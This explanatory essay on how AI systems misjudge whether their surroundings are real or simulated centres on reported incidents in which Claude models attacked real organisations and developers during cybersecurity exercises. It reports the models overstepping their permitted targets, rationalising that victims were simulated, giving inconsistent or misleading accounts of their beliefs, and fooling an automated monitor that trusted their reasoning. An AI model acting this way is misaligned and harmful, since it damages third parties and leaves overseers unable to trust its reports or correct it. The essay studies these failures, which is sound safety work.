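The team stresses that these results don't show that Gemini's picture of the scenario caused its behaviour. The scenarios were all artificial, so Gemini was right when it suspected this, but the tests can't show how often it mistakes a real situation for an artificial one. If it expressed suspicion in 60% of artificial scenarios and 60% of real ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and its suspicion would be no evidence that a scenario was artificial. Measuring this would require mixing genuine tasks with the invented ones. The study doesn't cover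 dates, so it doesn't show whether later versions of Gemini still get the year wrong.

### Contradicting the record

Gemini had to infer the date from indirect evidence. A language model can also get a fact wrong when the prompt states it outright.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can imitate a software system. Developers want these imitations so that other AI systems can practise on them. Each of the 400 samples contained the system's current records, a command and the program code that carries out the command. The model had to predict the system's reply and any changes to the records. Liu and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running the code.

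In one sample, the command marks task T-002 as completed, and the record lists the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the Record would not change and that the system would return an error message that the task was already completed. Two other models also got this sample wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a successor to the model Karpathy tried, invented an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the system would not find the task.

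Liu and colleagues think DeepSeek's general knowledge of task-management software probably overrode the record, because such software often guards against completing a task twice. In Bayesian terms, the prior would have been strong enough to outweigh a plain statement of fact. But this explanation is a conjecture about a single case. One could test it by replacing the command and the statuses with invented words, as Carro and colleagues did with medicines, and seeing whether the error disappears.

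Another sample also fits their conjecture. A command submitted three wildlife sightings dated more than 11 days apart, and the code in the prompt accepted all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the system would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted that it would reject valid latitudes, such as 38.75. Real software often has rules like these, but the code in the prompt had neither.

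The overall scores make the models look worse than these examples suggest. All seven models predicted the records correctly at least 99% of the time when a command changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. However, a single wrong value made the whole prediction count as wrong, and some values, such as the exact time the code ran, were impossible to know. The record for T-002 included a completion time in fractions of a second, so even a model that had read the status correctly could not have predicted the full record.

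The models answered without reasoning in writing first. In a supplementary run with written reasoning, DeepSeek's share of correct predictions for commands that changed something rose from 10% to 19%, while GPT's stayed the same. Some of DeepSeek's errors may therefore come from answering without reasoning first.

These errors could also mislead an AI system that trains on the imitation. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions involving three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. The system in training would read that its command had succeeded and see no evidence that the records were wrong, so its false picture could survive even without an extreme prior or an elastic hypothesis.

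### Predictive checks and "none of the above"

When contrary evidence does arrive, comparing hypotheses with each other can still miss it, as the coin example showed. A predictive check instead measures how far the leading hypothesis's predictions are from new data. A fair coin should land heads about 500 times in 1,000 tosses, give or take 16. A result of 600 is off by more than six times that margin, so something is wrong with the "fair" hypothesis, even though the "80%" hypothesis fits worse.

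The system has to make its prediction before it sees the data. If the assistant believes it is on a test copy, it could predict that no bank will confirm a payment tomorrow. If a confirmation then arrived, the assistant could no longer explain it away by claiming that a good simulation would have included one.

A system can also reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose it gives 1% to the possibility that the coin has some other bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and splits the rest evenly between 50% and 80%. A particular sequence of n tosses with h heads then has a probability under "none of the above" of

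∫₀¹ xʰ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʰ dx = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, h)],

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to place h heads among n tosses. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, this is slightly less than the probability under a fair coin. "None of the above" rises only to about 2%, mainly because "80%" has lost nearly all its share. For 600 heads in 1,000, it is 22 million times the probability under a fair coin, and "none of the above" rises above 99.99%. A reserve of 1% is enough to rescue the system from its false certainty, though it needs more than 100 tosses to do so.

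One can list every possible bias of a coin, but it is much harder to say how probable a confirmed payment is under "some situation I haven't thought of". If the assistant gives every surprise a high probability under "none of the above", it has created another elastic hypothesis. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a hypothesis that allows for every outcome can give each one only a low probability. Even if "none of the above" becomes the most probable hypothesis, the assistant still doesn't know what environment it is in until somebody or something proposes a new hypothesis.

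### The Model Discovery Agent

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system, MDA, that adds hypotheses when its current ones fit the data badly. The hypotheses are mathematical models, such as equations for the speed of a chemical reaction. MDA fits each hypothesis to the data, uses Bayes' rule to weigh them against each other, and chooses the next experiment. If the best hypothesis has too large an error, a language model proposes new ones. In the chemistry tests, the language model's prompt included the errors of the current hypotheses. The language model only proposes hypotheses, so its confidence doesn't affect how the hypotheses are weighted.

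The chemistry tests used 57 simulated reactions. Nine follow standard laws, and the other 48 combine several mechanisms. The speed of each reaction depends on seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. MDA started with three measurements, the nine standard laws, and up to 12 proposals from the language model. It then chose 22 more experiments.

In one run, the true law combined three mechanisms. After six measurements, the fit was poor, and MDA added five new equations. After eight measurements, its confidence in one equation was high enough that it discarded all but six equations. After 15, the fit was poor again, and MDA replaced three old equations with new ones. One of the new equations became the leading candidate, and the prediction error fell sharply.

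To measure the benefit of new hypotheses, Murphy compared MDA with a version limited to the nine standard laws. Both passed every test on the nine reactions that follow those laws. On the other 48, which don't follow them, MDA's pass rate after 15 measurements was 39.6 percentage points higher. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of equations proposed at the start from that of equations added after a poor fit, so it is more direct evidence for using a longer list of equations than for checking the fit.

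The check is weaker than it could be. Murphy describes a version that tests the best candidate on each new measurement before using that measurement for fitting. In the chemistry tests, MDA instead used the errors left over from its previous fit, so a surprising measurement could not trigger new proposals until the next step. It also used the median error, which prevents one bad measurement from triggering new proposals unnecessarily. But with 15 measurements, seven could have large errors without changing the median much. The shop's assistant would probably keep its false picture under such a check, because most of what it sees is consistent with a test copy and only a few observations, such as the bank's confirmation, are not.

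MDA assigns no probability to the possibility that every candidate is wrong. Its weights always add up to 1 over the current list, so a weight of 90% means only that a candidate is far ahead of the others on that list. MDA shortens the list when a candidate has such a weight and fits well, and Murphy acknowledges that this can discard an equation that would have become useful later.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that MDA has found the true law. Murphy scores predictions because different mechanisms can predict the same results. MDA passed one test with the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. In a test it failed, the true speed kept rising with the concentration of a substance, but after 15 measurements MDA favoured an equation in which the speed levels off. With all 25 measurements, MDA passed 78.4% of the tests, compared with 15.8% for an earlier system.

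### Looking where the candidates agree

MDA chooses experiments on which its candidates disagree. For a possible experiment a, it calculates

V(a) = Σₘ p(m) [μₘ(a) − μ̄(a)]²,

where p(m) is the weight of candidate m, μₘ(a) is its prediction and μ̄(a) is the weighted average of all the predictions. MDA then runs the experiment with the highest V. On 12 of the chemistry reactions, this reduced the prediction error after 15 measurements to about a third of what random experiments achieved.

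But V is zero wherever all the candidates make the same prediction, even if they are all wrong. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, tested what happens when the candidates agree on a wrong prediction. Two AI systems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find a curve by choosing where to measure it. The curve had a narrow peak, and none of the starting data came from it. Simple curves fit those data well and agreed with each other across the gap, so a system looking for disagreement had no reason to measure there. Both systems sampled the peak less often than a random search would have. The one that followed disagreement more closely missed it in all 32 trials.

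The trials that succeeded measured the gap early and then followed up on what they found. A system can do this by reserving some experiments for places where it has no data, whatever its candidates predict. If a peak covers 5% of the range, 20 measurements at random places have a 64% chance of hitting it at least once. These measurements will often seem wasted, because most gaps contain nothing unusual. Murphy's results suggest that measuring where the candidates disagree usually works well when the candidates are roughly right.

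If an assistant considers only "test copy" and "training exercise" as explanations of its environment, both predict that no parcel will ever leave the warehouse. However long it looks for observations that distinguish the two, it has no reason to check whether parcels leave. An engineer could find out by having the assistant phone the warehouse.

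## Why did Claude models call the real internet a simulation?

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models made the same kind of mistake as the assistant that took the live web shop for a test copy. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden information (the "flag") from a made-up company's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions said there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open, and Claude models attacked three real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September.

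| Model | What it took the real systems for | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Its malicious software ran on 15 outside systems, and it entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | It broke into one company's system |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | It downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
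| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It changed a system's settings and read one person's private information |

Only the first two models called the internet a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. But all four treated what they had found as part of the exercise. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

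### Certificates and the year 2026

Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real, and noted that publishing its malicious software there would then be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It went on to reject that possibility, and Anthropic's July account gives two of its reasons.

The first was that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. This is weak evidence of a simulation. A staged network often has to issue its own certificates, but a model can also meet unfamiliar names on the real internet, because authorities change after its training data end. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of meeting unfamiliar names in a staged network and a 20% chance on the real internet. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise the probability of staging from 50% to 75%.

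The certificates were genuine. The internal research model checked one authority's digital fingerprint against the published one and found an exact match.

Mythos 5's second reason was that the systems showed the date as 2026. But it was 2026, so real systems were almost certain to show that date. A staged network would probably show it too, since staged networks usually run on computers with working clocks. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and if some staged networks use invented dates, the correct date is slight evidence for the real internet. The date can suggest staging only to a model that is already sure it isn't 2026, which is the mistake Gemini 3 made about 2025.

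The internal research model went further and suggested that it might be in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". This hypothesis is elastic, because a replica that good would also show the right date and the right certificates. Mythos 5 produced a similar hypothesis when security companies' scanners began to install its software and it misidentified them as scripted actors.

### The same outputs, one at a time

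A model may make poor arguments because it is bad at judging certificates, not because it reads evidence unfairly. To test this, Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the run to separate copies of the model, without anything that came before it, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or simulated system. It then compared the answers with what the model had written about the outputs during the run. It did the same for the internal research model, but only for the period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

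| Reading of the outputs | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| In isolation: real | 79% | 66% |
| During the run: real | 1% | 31% |
| During the run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| During the run: ambiguous | – | 24% |
| During the run: no view stated | 27% | 7% |

Mythos 5 could therefore recognise signs of the real internet. During the run, however, it clearly labelled an output as such a sign only three times, and it retracted one of those labels in its next step.

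The two kinds of reading differ in prompting as well as context: researchers asked the separate copies a direct question, but nobody asked the model anything during the run. A model busy with a task has little reason to comment on every output. Counting only the outputs on which the model took a side allows for this. By that count, Mythos 5 called under 2% of outputs real, so its gap hardly changes. For the internal research model, the share called real rises from 31% to 45%, much closer to 66%.

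### How much could a prior explain?

The separate copies also lacked the statement that there was no internet access. That statement was false, but it came from the people who ran the exercise, so the model had good reason to believe it. The copies were also missing sound evidence of a simulation, because the early part of the run really was one.

Suppose an output is four times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. A reader who starts at even odds gives "real" a probability of 80% and labels the output real. A reader who has just learned that there is no internet access might start at 1%. For this reader the odds become

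1/99 × 4 ≈ 0.04,

so "real" has a probability of about 4%, and "simulated" is the sensible label. Both readers judge the output correctly, and they disagree only because of their priors. If most outputs were like this one, a prior alone could produce a gap as wide as the one for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5's own experience also gives it reason to consider a simulation likely from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias its models towards assuming they are in one. Security exercises also often include realistic details, so such details are weaker evidence of reality there than elsewhere.

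But five independent outputs of this strength would raise the odds for "real" to 4⁵/99, or about 10 to 1. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, though many of the outputs were not independent, since one well-built replica could produce them all. Even so, the evidence should have moved the model towards "real", or at least not away from it.

Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to its plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero by the time it published the software, around action 1,400. A strong prior in favour of simulation would have had its greatest effect at the start, but that was when the model was most willing to admit doubt.

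However, the decline doesn't require a motive. A language model reads its own earlier text at every step, so each time it writes "this is a simulation", it adds a sentence that it may later treat as support. It can then count the same weak inference many times, as if the engineers at the shop had filed a guess about the release and later mistaken it for evidence.

The long run also produced more text than the model could read at once, so the system twice replaced the history with a summary. The rate at which the model acknowledged real effects fell to almost zero after the first summary and jumped back to about 40% after the second. The internet had not changed, so the jump suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how its input described the situation.

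Anthropic doesn't report a test in which the separate copies were given the false statement along with each output, which would measure the effect of the prior more directly. If the share they called real fell from 79% to nearly 1%, the statement would explain most of the gap, but if it stayed high, the cause would have to be something that happened during the run.

Another incident with Mythos 5 comes close to one. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts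 to pressure a developer.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model decided it was probably "actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". (GitHub is a website where programmers share code.) So it got the date and the internet right, and still concluded that the developers belonged to the test. A false belief about internet access can't explain that. The model did know that the exercise used a simulated network, which was some reason to expect other staged elements, though hardly strangers on a public website.

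### Did the belief guide the actions?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by adding signs of either a real or a simulated system to the record of the run at two points before the harm occurred, and letting the model continue from there.

At the second point, just before the model committed to its plan, signs of a real system led it to write that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or "a very complete simulation" and proceeded "regardless".

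This looks like rationalisation, in which a model chooses an action first and then adjusts its reasons to fit. But the edits may have changed the model's wording more than its estimate of whether the system was real, in which case it would have had no reason to change course. At the end of these continuations, Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The share of answers saying they might was 17% after signs of a real system, 10% without any edit and 3% after signs of a simulation. These figures combine both points in the run and have wide margins of error.

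Anthropic also found that the model's answers depended on the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Whether a server is real doesn't depend on who reads the answer, so evidence about the server can't explain the difference. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. The model may also have taken the offer of privacy as a sign that it was expected to admit something.

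Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers to follow-up questions. It once put the probability that its target was real at 5%. The questioner reminded it that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1–2% or less. The question contained no information about the target, so the model had no reason to revise its estimate. When Anthropic challenged it in this way after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it fell back on claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

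The internal research model conceded more when a questioner accused it of explaining away the signs of a real internet. It at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. These answers are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the question suggested the bias and language models often agree with the person they are talking to. The replays, in which the model went through the same period of deliberation again, are better evidence. It concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of them.

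Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's hidden states with an experimental tool that describes them in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool's description contained a sign that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest or misleading.

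### Anthropic's two accounts

In its July account, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulations, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. Even then, Anthropic considered Mythos 5's behaviour less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

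By September Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

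Later replays cast particular doubt on one of the July account's more hopeful findings. The internal research model had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company, and because it was the newest of the three models, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if the stretches are not independent, it might never stop.

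The later account is better supported because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own words. The earlier account is still partly right, since the false statement about internet access gave the models a good reason to start with the wrong belief. But that statement doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became more confident in the belief as contrary evidence came in, or why it carried on when it admitted that the target might be real.

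A model can be reckless even when it doesn't believe it is in a simulation. Opus 4.7 agreed in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's and the company's website was reachable from inside the exercise. The inference from the name was a spurious association, and the model almost never asked whether anybody had given permission.

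AISI's investigators reached similar conclusions about their own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that a target was real. One-sided errors are typical of a biased reader, though a strong prior can also produce them.

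When an incident is recreated in a test, a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence, even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right for Mythos 5, which had reasoned the same way when real people were involved.

Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but it concerns the use of AI in the company's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

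Other critics think the models' beliefs are the wrong thing to focus on. BTW Media argued after the July account that Anthropic should decide whether to restart its tests based on whether the network prevents the model from reaching outside systems at all, not on whether the model can tell if a system is real. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it wants its models to behave well when isolation fails. The University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* calls for independent scrutiny of how companies train their models.

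### Where the habit may come from

Anthropic searched the models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of episodes in one stage of Mythos 5's training, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or program was only simulated. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was in fact in a sandbox, and this may be part of the problem, since nothing in these episodes would have taught it that the belief could be false.

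Anthropic doubts that training consistently encouraged this behaviour, because it became less common as training went on. Anthropic does regret leaving out some exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded for accepting failure. A version of the model trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better).

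Newer models behaved better in a recreated capture-the-flag exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program that ran the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### What made the models stop

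Hints that a system was real had little effect, but a plain statement changed what the model did. When Anthropic inserted a line into an output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original route to publishing the software. In 22% of the continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Its belief about the target could therefore affect its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

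Reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope also helped. Anthropic inserted this reminder as a message and varied how many turns the model took between it and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was just as valid three turns later, so the decline is a fault in the model. Anthropic calls it a "momentum effect" and suspects that the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. A simpler explanation is that the model gives more weight to whatever it read last, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Replacing the model's own actions with three turns of unrelated text would help distinguish them.

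Replays of the AISI incident also point to momentum. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack began to warn it that it might harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

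Timing may explain why this seems to conflict with AISI's finding, reported by The Indian Express, that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attack. AISI put that correction into a summary of what the model had already done, so it may have come too late to have the same effect.

The internal research model responded to a different kind of change. Its assigned target had shut down automatically mid-exercise, making the task impossible. Anthropic replayed the run with instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that the target was gone. When the replay began later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases.

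Anthropic reports this test only for the internal research model, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have done the same. But the early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task too, eight times in all, and a software fault kept it going.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also checked whether an automatic monitor, a language model that reads the record of a run and flags dangerous actions, would have caught the attacks. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

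A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can't give an independent second opinion, just as the FBI examiner couldn't once he knew his colleague's conclusion before looking at the fingerprint. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. In the internal research model's run, the monitor probably detected the harm only because the model had written about it, and the actions alone looked much like an ordinary exercise. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any run that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

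### When should doubt stop an action?

Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real and carried on. Whether 5% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of the action if the target is simulated, and H the harm if it is real. The expected value of acting is

(1 − p) × B − p × H,

which is positive only if

p < B / (B + H).

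If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. At 5%, the expected value is 0.95B − 5B = −4.05B, where B is the benefit, so the model should have stopped. Continuing at 5% makes sense only if the harm is less than 19 times the benefit, which is hard to believe when the benefit is a flag in an exercise and the harm is an attack on strangers' computers.

The model's revised estimate of 1–2% doesn't justify the attack either, but it comes suspiciously close, with an expected value of −1.02B at 2% and just below zero at 1%. The words "or less" would make the expected value positive without any new evidence.

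Mythos 5 also argued that its next step, registering a throwaway account, would do little harm in itself. But the account was useful only for publishing the software, so the step should be judged by the harm of the whole plan. If each step were judged separately, a model could approve every step up to the last one.

For Opus 4.7, p is the probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. When Anthropic asked the model to divide its probability among three possibilities, it gave this one 25% on average, which is about 25 times the limit if the stakes are the same.

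The formula also gives a possible reason why permission to give up can matter. Suppose a model has learned to expect a penalty F for abandoning a task. Acting then looks better than stopping whenever p is less than (B + F)/(B + H). If H is 100B and F is 20B, the limit rises from 1% to 21%, so a model that seriously doubts its target is simulated may still continue. Telling it that it can stop without penalty brings the limit back to 1%. Nobody has shown that the models weigh their options this way, but the internal research model behaved as the formula predicts.

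Biased reasoning makes p too small, while recklessness makes the limit too high. Correcting the recklessness is not enough if the bias remains, because a model that argues its estimate down from 50% to 0.5% will fall below even a strict limit.

For this reason, it may be safer to have a rule that doesn't depend on the model's estimate of p. Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, contains such a rule. A model that suspects a test should "behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In the same essay, cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often its newer Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but says little about how this changes the model's behaviour. The incidents with Mythos 5 suggest that the effect can be large, and that it can occur even when the model isn't being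 tested.
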